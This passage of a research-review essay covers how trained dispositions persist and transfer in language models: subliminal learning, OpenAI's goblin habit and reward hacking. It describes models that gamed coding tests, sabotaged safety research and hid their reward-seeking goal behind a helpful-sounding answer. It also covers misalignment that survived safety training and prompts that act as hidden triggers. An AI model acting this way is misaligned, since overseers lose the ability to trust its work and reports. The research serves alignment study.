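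The distance between the test and the planted text best explains that. The effect in OpenAI's experiment shrank steadily as the tests became less like the documents. Something similar happened in the shipping game when Baines and colleagues demonstrated only five of the seven rules during fine-tuning. Their largest model followed the other two rules, which had appeared only in midtraining, 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model never trained on them. For a smaller model, the figures were 37% and 26%. The gains shrank further when the midtraining documents described those two rules without worked examples.

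The method of later training also affects whether a model uses what it has learned. In one of Baines and colleagues' models, midtraining increased rule-following by 34 points when it was followed by supervised fine-tuning on examples that fitted both motives, but by only 8 points when it was followed by reinforcement learning on the same kind of task. Versions that reasoned before answering sometimes quoted the rules word for word and then chose the cheaper ship, so they still knew the rules but did not act on them.

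The main exception is Anthropic's result, in which the planted values did carry over to an unfamiliar situation. This may be because of what the documents contained. OpenAI's documents described invented AI systems making particular choices, while Anthropic's explained the principles and character of Claude, the AI that the model would later play. Li, Wichers and colleagues found in *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026) that two models given identical alignment training can still adopt different values if they first learned from different documents of this kind.

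Kutasov and colleagues also found that supervised fine-tuning worked better when the examples included reasons. Training on examples in which an AI avoided misconduct lowered the model's rate of misconduct from 22% to 15%. Examples that also showed the AI reasoning about its values lowered the rate to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the AI advised people on their own ethical dilemmas, worked just as well and carried over better to other tests.

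But the two companies also used different models, different reinforcement learning and mostly different tests, and any of these could explain the gap between their results. To test whether principles last better than examples, researchers could train copies of one model on equal amounts of each company's documents, then give the copies the same later training and tests.

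## How a retired personality's habit spread through GPT-5 models

OpenAI's goblins are a well-documented case, in a commercial product, of a disposition passing from one model to the next without anyone intending it.

### A reward for creature metaphors

In November 2025, soon after OpenAI launched GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked the model's answers for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen it mention goblins and gremlins a few times asked colleagues to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find the increases especially alarming at the time.

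The words became more common again with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI traced them to a source. One of the personalities users could choose for ChatGPT, "Nerdy", came with instructions to be a playful mentor who undercuts pretension. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins.

The instructions explained only part of this. OpenAI compared answers the model had given to the same tasks during reinforcement learning, some with creature words and some without. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher. OpenAI had meant to reward playfulness and had not noticed that the reward favoured one way of being playful.

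The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions. But as creature words became more common in Nerdy answers, they also became more common in other answers, by nearly the same proportion. For example, if the share of Nerdy answers with a goblin had tripled from 4% to 12%, the share of other answers with one would have risen from 0.05% to about 0.15%. Most goblins would still have appeared in Nerdy answers, even though the model had become more likely to mention them to every user.

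### Why ending the reward was not enough

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins became rarer in GPT-5.4's answers. If former Nerdy users then got the same kind of answers as everyone else, mentions should have fallen by about two thirds. The remaining third came from a habit in the model's parameters, which retiring the personality's instructions doesn't change. GPT-5.5 never had Nerdy, yet it used creature words more often than GPT-5.4 did.

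The habit probably reached GPT-5.5 because models' rewarded answers were reused as fine-tuning examples. A model that learns to imitate a good answer also picks up its incidental features, and the examples stay in the dataset after the reward that shaped them is removed. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as verbal tics, though most mentions of frogs were justified.

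However, GPT-5.5's training began before OpenAI found the cause, so the model may have learned the habit from the old reward as well as from old answers. OpenAI did not report how much each contributed.

Besides retiring the personality, OpenAI removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered creature words out of its training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, so OpenAI also gave Codex, its coding agent, a written instruction. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which forbids Codex to mention goblins, pigeons or any other creature unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's query. The instruction suppresses the habit without removing it. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for users who want the creature references.

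No comparable counts for GPT-5.6 or the GPT-6 series seem to be public, so it is unclear whether the changes to the reward and the data ended the habit.

### What a verbal habit shows about values

The goblin case shows that a narrow reward can change behaviour outside the setting where it applied, and it strongly suggests that a model's outputs can pass the change to its successor. It doesn't show that values spread as easily. A model can mention a goblin in almost any answer, but a new value would have to change its decisions in many different situations.

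A verbal habit can also have a mundane cause. TechSpot's *Newer AI models are swearing more, and it usually means they're failing* (2026) reports that newer models swear more, and that they do so mostly when they are stuck.

The habit of mentioning goblins was unusually easy to trace because it involved a word that anyone could count. OpenAI still needed several months to get from its first count to the cause. If a model had instead learned to slightly favour one company's products, there would have been no single word to count or filter out.

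### Traits that pass through numbers

Some traits can pass from one model to another through data that seem unrelated to them, which Cloud and co-authors reported in 2025 and called subliminal learning. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) describes the main experiment, in which Cloud's team told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. They removed any outputs that referred to the trait, then fine-tuned a "student", another copy of the same original model, on the rest. The student chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Broadly misaligned teachers also passed on their misalignment through numbers.

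Gisler and colleagues found a similar effect with ordinary sentences. They told GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, that it loved dolphins, then asked it to paraphrase 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects. Another model rejected paraphrases that changed the meaning. A student model trained on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases chose dolphins 19 points more often than one whose teacher had no favourite animal. The difference was still 18 points when the sentences insulted dolphins. The effect was strong for only two of the five animals tested, and for owls it was too small to distinguish from chance. Where it occurred, checking the meaning of each example would not have prevented it.

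Qureshi (2026), summarising an interview with Cloud's co-author Owain Evans, compares the numbers to a fingerprint of the model that produced them. Training a model to like owls slightly changes how it picks numbers, and a model that learns to pick numbers the same way acquires some of the liking for owls.

In a toy model of how this could work, two weights, u and v, both start at zero. The model's choice of numbers depends on u + v, and its preference for owls depends on v alone. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises v to 1, which also raises u + v to 1. A student starts from the same weights and is trained only to match the teacher's u + v. Ordinary training raises both weights equally, to 0.5 each, so the student gains half of the teacher's preference for owls from data that never mentions them. A differently organised student, whose preference for owls depends on a third weight,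 w, could match the numbers perfectly without gaining the preference.

Cloud and co-authors proved a general version of this for a student that starts from the same weights as its teacher. A small enough step towards imitating the teacher, on any data, cannot make the student worse at what the teacher learned. The proof covers only one training step. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) extends the explanation to many steps, using a small network that recognises handwritten digits.

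*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) investigates what the student learns by examining activations, the long lists of numbers a language model produces as it processes text. Researchers can often change a model's behaviour by adding a fixed list, called a steering vector, to its activations. Blank and colleagues calculated the average change in a teacher's activations when they told it to love a certain animal. When they removed this vector while the teacher was generating numbers, its students picked up almost none of the preference. Adding the vector to a model that hadn't been told to love anything was enough for its students to acquire the preference. The students had learned a closely matching vector.

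This also helps explain why some traits don't transfer. Adding the vector for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs had no effect on a Qwen model's stated preferences, and its students did not learn those preferences either.

### When teacher and student are different models

Early experiments suggested that subliminal learning works only if developers fine-tune teacher and student from the same pretrained base model. If so, a developer could block it by starting each generation from a new base. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested whether the shared base is necessary. They used 160-million-parameter Pythia models, which exist in versions with different starting weights or a different order of pretraining text. They trained students on numbers from teachers with a favourite animal, and control students on numbers from models without one.

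| Teacher and student | Students that chose the animal more than any control did | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of text | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order of text | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

All four figures in the middle column are well above chance, so a shared base is not necessary. Without one, however, the effect through numbers was usually tiny.

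Students that shared a base model with their teacher lost their advantage when students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token instead of from finished sequences. Developers often use this method to train small models from large ones. With it, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. This is somewhat easier to explain than learning from numbers, because the probabilities also cover animal names. When Tang and colleagues left those names out in a variant of the method, transfer dropped sharply.

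Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) doubt that subliminal learning is a reliable channel. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, they attribute it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains small matrices added to them. The effect was strongest with matrices of intermediate size and vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. Student models trained on the outputs of a teacher model that favored wolves named wolves in up to 50% of answers with the system prompt used in their training, but in only about 13% with an empty one. Before training, the figure was 9%.

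Tang and colleagues found transfer when training all the weights of a small Pythia model, so LoRA isn't always necessary. But most of this research is about small models' preferences for particular animals, so it gives little idea of how strongly a commercial model's values would pass to its successor.

### Ten generations of owls

The original experiments covered only one teacher and one student, so they couldn't show whether a trait keeps fading or settles at some level. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) continued the chain for ten generations. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to prefer owls, had it generate numbers, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on them. Each copy generated the numbers for the next, so only the first teacher was trained on text about owls.

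They ran three such chains and gave every model 20 different prompts asking it to choose an animal. The teachers mentioned owls in every answer. The first generation of students did so in 55.6% of answers and the tenth in 21.1%. The original Qwen model never mentioned owls in 300 answers.

After the first step, each generation kept on average about 90% of the previous generation's trait, which gives a half-life of around six generations. If every generation had kept only 55.6%, 0.3% of the trait would have been left after ten. The retention rate rose from 86% between generations one and five to 93% between five and ten. The trait may have weakened most at the first step because the teacher had learned from text about owls, while every later model learned only from numbers. Vo and colleagues can't tell whether the trait would eventually disappear or level off.

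These chains are not typical, because the researchers picked two of the three teachers for producing plenty of usable numbers. Eight teachers whose training differed only by random variation all mentioned owls every time, but the share of their outputs that passed the filter ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%. A teacher that answers mostly in words gives its students little to learn from, and the trait died out in a separate chain that started with such a teacher.

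A trait can also survive without showing up in tests of behaviour. With an empty system prompt, the tenth-generation models mentioned no owls in 180 answers, but their activations had shifted in the same direction as the teachers' on every prompt. When the researchers added the tenth-generation models' shift to the original Qwen model, it mentioned owls in 19% of answers, again with an empty system prompt.

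The owl trait faded over the generations, but the goblin habit grew stronger. Vo and colleagues cite research by Roe and co-authors in which models repeatedly learned from text that openly displayed a trait. The seven traits they tested usually faded or held steady, and in the rare runs where one grew stronger, the model's writing got worse. Copying alone therefore seems unlikely to explain why GPT-5.5 used more creature words than GPT-5.4. It is more likely that the old reward still affected the model, or that OpenAI's methods for choosing good examples favoured playful answers. If so, the habit should fade once the reward is removed, and filtering the data should speed this up.

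### Models that have read only old text

Language models also inherit attitudes from the people who wrote their training text. An ordinary model learns from text written in many periods, so it is hard to tell which period an attitude came from. Several groups have therefore trained models from scratch only on text from before a chosen year.

One of the largest is Talkie, which has 13 billion parameters. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) describes its training text as 260 billion tokens of English published before 1930, including books, newspapers, patents and court decisions. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) lists two others, TypewriterLM and Ranke-4B. TypewriterLM has 7.24 billion parameters and learned from English text written before 1913. Ranke-4B is a family of 4-billion-parameter models with cut-off years from 1913 to 1946. Voth, who co-wrote the studies of German antisemitism, is one of its makers.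 Comparing versions of Ranke-4B could show how a model's outlook changes when its training text includes a world war.

Developers normally teach a model to hold a conversation using examples written by living people or current AI models, which would bring modern views into a historical model. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) explains that the answers in TypewriterLM's examples were instead taken directly from historical documents. The paper also measures how probable historical models rated descriptions of 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. These models assigned lower probabilities to descriptions of events after their cut-off, while the date made little difference for a modern model.

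Evidence about the values these models express is mostly anecdotal. In Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, a blogger asked Talkie about the future. Its answer mentioned Heaven and "the end of all things terrestrial", which the blogger thought sounded like a late nineteenth-century Christian. When asked 70 times to describe itself, Talkie usually described a man, often in London, with an occupation such as physician, journalist or "Gentleman".

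Those answers reflect the outlook of people who published books, and few servants or farm labourers did. A historical model can therefore miss what most people of the time believed. *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, adds that a model may also smooth over differences between the people who did write.

*Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (Underwood, 2025) warns that ordinary models can instead carry present-day assumptions into historical settings, even with careful prompting or fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on old text produced a style convincing enough to fool an automated judge, but human readers could still tell the results from real historical writing. Changing a model's style may be easier than changing the outlook it acquired in pretraining.

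### Rules written for weaker models

Companies also write down how they want their models to behave, in documents often called model specs, which they present as provisional. OpenAI writes its spec for up to three months ahead, and Anthropic expects its constitution for Claude to change in important ways. In May 2026, *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design*, by the research organisation Forethought, argued that the behaviour these documents describe may still carry over to much more capable models, for which it could be badly suited. The paper identifies four kinds of inertia that could cause this.

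Direct inertia doesn't require a human decision. Companies train new models on answers and reasoning from old ones, and new models also learn from what people write about AI online. Forethought concedes that companies select most of the reused answers because they are correct, not because they express particular values. It also expects that developers can overcome this inertia when a behaviour is easy to notice and define, since they can train against it. Abstract attitudes and goals may be harder to change.

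The goblin habit broadly supports this. It was about as easy to notice and define as a disposition can be, yet it reached one more model before OpenAI found the cause. Subliminal learning makes the concern about less visible traits more plausible, but so far the effect has been much weaker when a model was trained on numbers generated by a model with a different base.

Institutional inertia comes from within the company. Legal teams, researchers and executives have to agree on any major change to a spec, training methods may depend on the current one, and the people who wrote it may be attached to it. Billions of conversations have also shown where the current rules go wrong, while new rules could fail in unexpected ways. Forethought worries most about a period in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors and hurried staff keep the old rules as a safe default. It acknowledges that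 experts disagree about how likely this is, and that AI systems might help rewrite the rules. But it doubts they would make this easy, partly because there is no clear way to tell whether a new spec is better, and partly because a misaligned model could sabotage the work.

Users and outside developers create a third kind of inertia because they get used to how current models behave. OpenAI found it hard to withdraw GPT-4o, whose manner many users liked. Other companies' software may rely on a model to refuse harmful requests, so a model that refused less would force those companies to add safeguards. This inertia applies only to existing uses of AI, and the most important uses may still be to come.

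Finally, public expectations can turn a behaviour into a norm. If people know that AI models are politically impartial, a government that demands a loyal one will visibly break that norm, and voters may object. Forethought thinks this would protect good behaviour more than bad, but is unsure how strong the effect is and expects it to weaken if more companies train advanced models with more varied behaviour.

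Only direct inertia has much experimental support. The argument for the other three rests mainly on how companies, software standards and public opinion have worked in the past.

Forethought recommends that companies prepare for changes early by drafting alternative specs and building the training data and tests to go with them. It also advises extra care when models gain an ability for which no standard behaviour exists yet, such as negotiating with people other than their users. One of its examples of a change to prepare for concerns corrigibility, a model's willingness to let people correct it. Forethought thinks companies may eventually want models that rely more on their own sense of what is good, though it admits that this is disputed. Preparing for such a change would also make it easier to weaken human control too early.

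## Reward hacking and what later safety training left in place

Forethought expects developers to overcome a model's inertia when a bad behaviour is easy to notice and define. Cheating on programming tasks seems to be such a behaviour, and the standard remedy is more training. In a study that MacDiarmid and co-authors at Anthropic published in November 2025, more training corrected a model's behaviour in conversation but left much of its misbehaviour in place elsewhere.

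### A model that learned to cheat

In reinforcement learning on programming tasks, a program usually scores the model's code by running tests on it. Some of these tests have loopholes. In one example from *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), the model's code exits and reports success before any test can fail, so the model earns full marks for a function that doesn't work.

*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, summarises an experiment in which Anthropic first trained a model on factual information about reward hacks, then gave it reinforcement learning on tasks it could hack. The model reliably learned to exploit those tasks. At about the same point in training, it began to misbehave in ways unrelated to passing tests, such as trying to sabotage safety research.

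The researcher Owain Evans described some of this behaviour in the interview that Qureshi summarised. When someone asked the model about its goals, it reasoned privately that its real goal was to get as much reward as possible and that people would not like this. It then answered that its goal was to be a helpful, harmless assistant. Anthropic also had the model help with safety research in a real codebase, using the company's coding tool, Claude Code. The model tried to sabotage the work, and Evans thought it made a reasonable attempt.

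OpenAI had found a narrower effect a few months earlier. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained models to cheat on real coding problems. These models scored zero on the main test of broad misalignment, which looks for malicious or unethical answers to 44 questions, but they deceived people, made things up and undermined oversight more often than before. Both companies found deception and sabotage, but their results differ on how broadly the models became misaligned.

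### Well behaved in chats

Anthropic then gave the cheating model ordinary safety training, using reinforcement learning from human feedback on chat-like prompts. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional misalignment* that the misaligned behaviour disappeared from chat-like tests but persisted in agent tasks, which a model carries out by itself with software tools. Up to 70% of the original misalignment remained on some of these tasks.

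The same safety training had a retention rate of zero in one setting and up to 0.7 in another, and an average over both would hide this difference. For example, a model might misbehave in 20% of both chats and agent tasks before the training, and in 0% of chats and 14% of agent tasks afterwards. An evaluator who ran nine chats for every agent task would measure an overall rate of 1.4% and might conclude that the training had removed 93% of the problem.

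Kutasov and colleagues blamed a similar gap for blackmail by earlier Claude models, but they believed that behaviour came from pretraining. In this case, Anthropic saw the misbehaviour develop during reinforcement learning, so the model had acquired the disposition there and then kept part of it.

### Why a correction may reach only what it samples

Reinforcement learning can reward or penalise only what a model does on the training prompts. If those prompts are all chats, a model that behaves well only in chats gets the same reward as one that behaves well everywhere, just as running to the end of a CoinRun level got the same reward as seeking the coin. The biases of the training method then determine which of the two models emerges.

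One such bias favours small changes. In on-policy reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own current attempts, so training mostly strengthens answers it was already fairly likely to give. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared this method with supervised fine-tuning, training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. When the two methods did equally well on the new task, the models trained with reinforcement learning had kept more of their old skills. The difference was largest in mathematics, where even small gains from supervised fine-tuning led to a sharp loss on other tasks.

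An experiment by Shenfeld and colleagues on a much smaller network helps explain why. They trained the network on pictures of digits and clothing, then on digits alone. For a picture of an even digit, any even digit counted as a correct answer. Reinforcement learning strengthened whichever correct answers the network already tended to give. Supervised fine-tuning taught it arbitrarily chosen correct answers, which could be very different from the ones it tended to give, and it forgot more about clothing than it did with reinforcement learning.

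The researchers measured how far training had moved each network by the KL divergence between its new and old answers on the new task. This distance accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in the small network and 71% in the language models. Supervised fine-tuning caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning when the researchers chose the correct labels closest to the network's original answers. Forgetting therefore seems to depend on how far training moves a model, and on-policy reinforcement learning usually moves it less than supervised fine-tuning does.

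*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that supervised fine-tuning causes more forgetting in language models. In its simplified simulations, however, the order could reverse if the starting model's behaviour had a single peak instead of several. The paper argues that real language models are closer to the case with several peaks.

Shenfeld and colleagues also proved, under simplifying assumptions, that reinforcement learning of this kind settles on the fully rewarded behaviour closest to the starting model. To apply this to safety training, suppose a model misbehaves in 60% of chats and 60% of agent tasks, and is trained only on chats. The new model's distance from the old one is ln(1/0.4), or about 0.92, where training removes all the misbehaviour, and zero where nothing changes. If half of all prompts are chats, the two possible outcomes compare as follows.

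| Outcome | Reward in training | Misbehaviour in agent tasks | Average distance from starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaves well only in chats | Full | 60% | 0.46 |
| Behaves well everywhere | Full | 0% | 0.92 |

Training that prefers the smallest sufficient change will choose the first outcome.

In a real network, chats and agent tasks share many parameters, so correcting behaviour in chats also partly corrects it in agent tasks. Suppose the sum of a general score and a chat score determines how often a model misbehaves in chats, and the sum of the same general score and an agent score determines how often it misbehaves in agent tasks. Both sums start at 2, which the standard logistic formula converts to a probability of 88%. Training on chats lowers the general score and the chat score by 2 each, so the chat sum falls to −2, or 12%. The agent score doesn't change, so the agent sum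 falls only to 0, and the model still misbehaves in 50% of agent tasks.

Anthropic's results look more like this second example than the first, but neither example shows that a bias towards small changes caused them. Shenfeld and colleagues measured skills, not values, and their largest model had 7 billion parameters. Their proof concerns distance on the task being trained, while the first example also includes distance on agent tasks. Still, it is reasonable to guess that a method which protects old skills outside the training prompts will also protect old faults there.

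### Permission to cheat

The most direct remedy is to close the loophole, since training can't strengthen a hack that never earns a reward. Another is to widen the safety training to include agent tasks. In the first example above, a model that behaved well only in chats would then lose reward. But developers can only close loopholes they have found and include situations they have thought of.

In inoculation prompting, developers add an instruction to the training prompts that permits or requests the unwanted behaviour, then leave it out when people use the model. They don't have to stop the hack itself. *Shallow Beliefs* includes an instruction to hack whenever possible, because this will help researchers find weak spots in their training tasks. A model that hacks under this instruction is doing what its developers asked, so it has less reason to learn that it is the kind of assistant that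 betrays them.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, demonstrated the idea with a harmless example. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on Spanish, all-capitals answers to mathematics questions. Without any added instruction, the model learned both habits. When every training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the model still learned to use capitals, but it answered in English once they removed the instruction.

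They suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish unsurprising, so training need not change the model's general behaviour much. A prompt that resembled a working one but did not describe the unwanted behaviour gave no protection, which supports this explanation. In another experiment, they taught a model that an assistant called Alice writes in capitals and one called Bob writes in Spanish. Inoculation prompts that relied on these associations worked only after the model had learned them.

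In Anthropic's study, inoculation reduced misalignment by 75% to 90%, and the company has begun using the method to train Claude. But misalignment remained, especially in agent tasks, when the researchers took existing examples of hacking, rewrote the prompts to permit it, and fine-tuned a model on the result.

Inoculation prompting has also had good results in other tests. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two Qwen models with 7 and 8 billion parameters hacked nearly every training task under an inoculation prompt, but almost never hacked after researchers removed it. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, a separate paper with the same main title, tried the method in four settings and found that it did little to reduce the skills they wanted the model to learn. They also found that prompts which drew out the bad behaviour most strongly before training gave the best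 protection, which helps developers choose a prompt in advance.

Inoculation has drawbacks. A model that hacks nearly every task during training gets little practice at solving those tasks honestly. The method can also weaken a habit developers want. In Tan and colleagues' GPT-4.1 experiment, the prompt about Spanish made the model worse at learning to write in capital letters, though this did not happen with a Qwen model.

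A more serious drawback is that the inoculation prompt can later trigger misaligned answers. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions wrongly, using a prompt that told it to. When they later used the same prompt with unrelated questions, 21.6% of the answers were misaligned if the training examples had come from a different model, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them itself, which is closer to on-policy training. Including reasoning in the training examples also seems to help. In a similar experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, the share of misaligned answers fell from 18.4% to 3.1% when the examples included the reasoning behind each answer. Anthropic used both on-policy training and reasoning, which may explain why inoculation worked better in its experiments.

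Triggers can be hard to guess. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 harmless answers that together matched Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. Without inoculation, the model called itself Hitler in 31% of answers when the question used the same unusual format as the training examples. The researchers inoculated other copies by telling them during training to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Most copies rarely or never called themselves Hitler without a system prompt, but nearly always did so when the researchers repeated the inoculation prompt. Some often did so even when told never to adopt an unexpected character. A different inoculation prompt worked much better, so these results show that inoculation can fail this way, not that it usually does.

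All of Dubiński and colleagues' experiments used supervised fine-tuning, so they don't show how strong the triggers are after full reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on invented documents doesn't seem to be a substitute for an inoculation prompt, since *Shallow Beliefs* reports that it did not inoculate models against the broader misalignment that follows from reward hacking.

### Misalignment that reverses quickly

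Emergent misalignment can be much easier to remove than Anthropic's results suggest. Betley and co-authors discovered it by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't mention them. The model then began to praise Nazis, give dangerous medical advice and lie about facts, though the training examples contained none of this.

Wang and colleagues studied what such training changes inside a model. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into many features that people can try to interpret. Out of 2.1 million features, they identified ten that most strongly controlled the misalignment. The strongest, which they called the "toxic persona", responded most to speech by morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned versions behave better.

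One proposed explanation for emergent misalignment is that the model learned to imitate malicious characters in pretraining and that fine-tuning on bad answers brings them out. A character that would write sabotaged code would probably do other bad things too. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found features linked to such characters in four open models. Strengthening a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. When the researchers searched a million web documents for text that activated these features, they found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers based on them did. The features may therefore come from ordinary text, but the assistant seems to adopt them mainly when training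 shows an assistant behaving that way.

If fine-tuning only brings out an existing character, a small correction might be enough to suppress it again. Wang and colleagues took the version of GPT-4o that had learned from 6,000 examples of insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, about 2% as many examples as in the original training, 0.1% of its answers were misaligned, a single ambiguous case. Fine-tuning on correct health advice instead worked almost as well, leaving 0.5% misaligned.

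Even here, the correction worked best on the cases it sampled. On a wider set of tests, some misbehaviour had not returned to its original level after 180 steps. The copy trained on health advice kept writing more insecure code than the copy trained on secure code.

*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to be cautious about quick recoveries in small experiments, which may depend partly on incidental features of the training examples. Rao and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on sound advice, then on risky advice again. In their first results, which seemed even better than OpenAI's, 40 examples of sound advice restored good behaviour, and the second round of risky advice barely affected the model. But the sound answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they made the lengths similar, most of the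 rapid recovery disappeared, and they could make the corrected model misaligned again. OpenAI's data may not have had the same flaw.

The old behaviour also returns faster after a correction. Huang and colleagues, who had found this with film reviews, found it again with emergent misalignment. When they repeated the harmful training on corrected models, misalignment returned within a few steps, and sooner if the first round had lasted longer. They advise developers not to judge a correction by behaviour alone.

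Some misalignment can also remain after safety training and reappear when a prompt contains a particular cue, without any further training. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, then on 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations. The resulting model gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When the prompt asked for answers formatted as Python code, 0.41% were misaligned, about ten times the rate without that cue. That rate is still low, but Evans points out that even a 1-in-1,000 chance of serious misbehaviour would affect many people if a billion used the model.

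Correcting the model afterwards still worked far better than mixing good examples in with the bad ones. When Dubiński and colleagues trained a model on 20% insecure code and 80% good conversations, it again looked safe on ordinary questions, but it gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time with the Python cue. A developer who didn't know the training data included insecure code would have little reason to test for that cue.

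It is therefore unclear why Anthropic's safety training left so much more in place than these corrections did. Anthropic's model had learned to cheat through reinforcement learning, which may instill a disposition more firmly than a few thousand fine-tuning examples do. Its agent tests may also have resembled the tasks in which it learned to cheat, as the Python cue resembled the insecure code. Nobody seems to have varied these factors one at a time.

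### Rewarding good traits

Anthropic's safety training came after the model had learned to cheat. In June 2026, OpenAI reported an attempt to reward good behaviour during the main reinforcement learning instead. Jagadeesh and colleagues had a language model write difficult conversations that tested 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness, caution about risks and openness to correction. The conversations covered 12 subjects, such as health, law and engineering, and made up 5% of one model's training data. A comparison model trained with the same amount of computing received only the usual data.

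The first model did better on 44 of 53 tests from outside the training data, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 tests, and the model did significantly worse on three. Sixteen of the tests used real conversations between users and OpenAI's models. The average gain on these was 3.6 points, which implies about 11.5 points on the other 37. Some of the improvement may therefore depend on the model recognising a test, although the two groups of tests also differ in other ways.

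The rewards mattered more than the conversations. When Jagadeesh and colleagues kept the same conversations but rewarded only general helpfulness, scores did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests. With the original rewards, the model improved without getting worse at scientific knowledge, mathematics or programming. It became more cautious, refusing 2.7% of everyday requests compared with 1.5% for the comparison model. Refusals don't account for most of the improvement, because the model still scored higher on 19 of 20 tests when only questions that both models answered were counted.

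Training on one subject also improved behaviour in others. A third model's 5% consisted entirely of conversations about health, and it did better on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. Some of these were coding tasks that a model could pass only by cheating, and on those its score for good behaviour rose from 0.14 to 0.40 out of 1. So reinforcement learning on conversations can improve behaviour in other kinds of task, which makes it less likely that Anthropic's correction failed only because it used chats. But the model still cheated a lot, and OpenAI, unlike Anthropic, was not trying to undo a habit that a model had already learned.

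Jagadeesh and colleagues also tested how well the good behaviour lasted. They fine-tuned both the model and an earlier version from before reinforcement learning to give inaccurate or unsafe medical advice. The table shows how far each version's test scores fell, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Test | Fall without reinforcement learning | Fall after rewarding good traits |
|---|---|---|
| Health advice | 0.35 | 0.31 |
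| Health advice for professionals | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Broad misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Questions about the model's goals and values | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's rules for its models | 0.27 | 0.16 |

The harmful training still taught both models to give bad medical advice, but it damaged the second model's behaviour on other subjects much less. The traits that model was rewarded for may not explain the difference, because the first model had not been through any reinforcement learning. Long reinforcement learning might make many dispositions harder to change, good or bad. Jagadeesh and colleagues could have settled this with their comparison model, which had the same amount of ordinary reinforcement learning, but they did not use it in this test.

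Jagadeesh and colleagues did include the comparison model in a test of harmful instructions, where the case for training on good traits is stronger. When a prompt told each model to act as a careless medical adviser, the comparison model's average score on five health tests fell from 0.40 to 0.14, while the score of the model trained on good traits fell only from 0.46 to 0.34. Both models improved by about the same amount when a prompt told them to be careful, so the training had not simply made the model ignore instructions. The researchers warn that a method for making good traits hard to remove could do the same for bad ones.

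## What the human and machine cases share and where they differ

People and language models can both keep following a rule after the reasons for it have gone. People keep learning, while a finished model's parameters change only when someone trains it again. But a developer can also change a model in ways that no parent or government can change a person. The table compares the main cases.

| Disposition | Formative conditions | When they ended | What stored it | What renewed it | How fast it faded | What correction achieved |
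|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistrust in Africa | Slave raiding | About a century before the 2005 survey | People's beliefs and, to a lesser extent, local institutions | Perhaps weak institutions and avoidance of strangers | Unknown | Untested |
| Antisemitism in German towns | Medieval hostility, visible in the massacres of 1348–50 | Unclear, but few Jews remained by 1550 | Local families and customs | Perhaps festivals, sermons and carvings | Perhaps 6% a generation | No deliberate attempt studied; migration weakened it |
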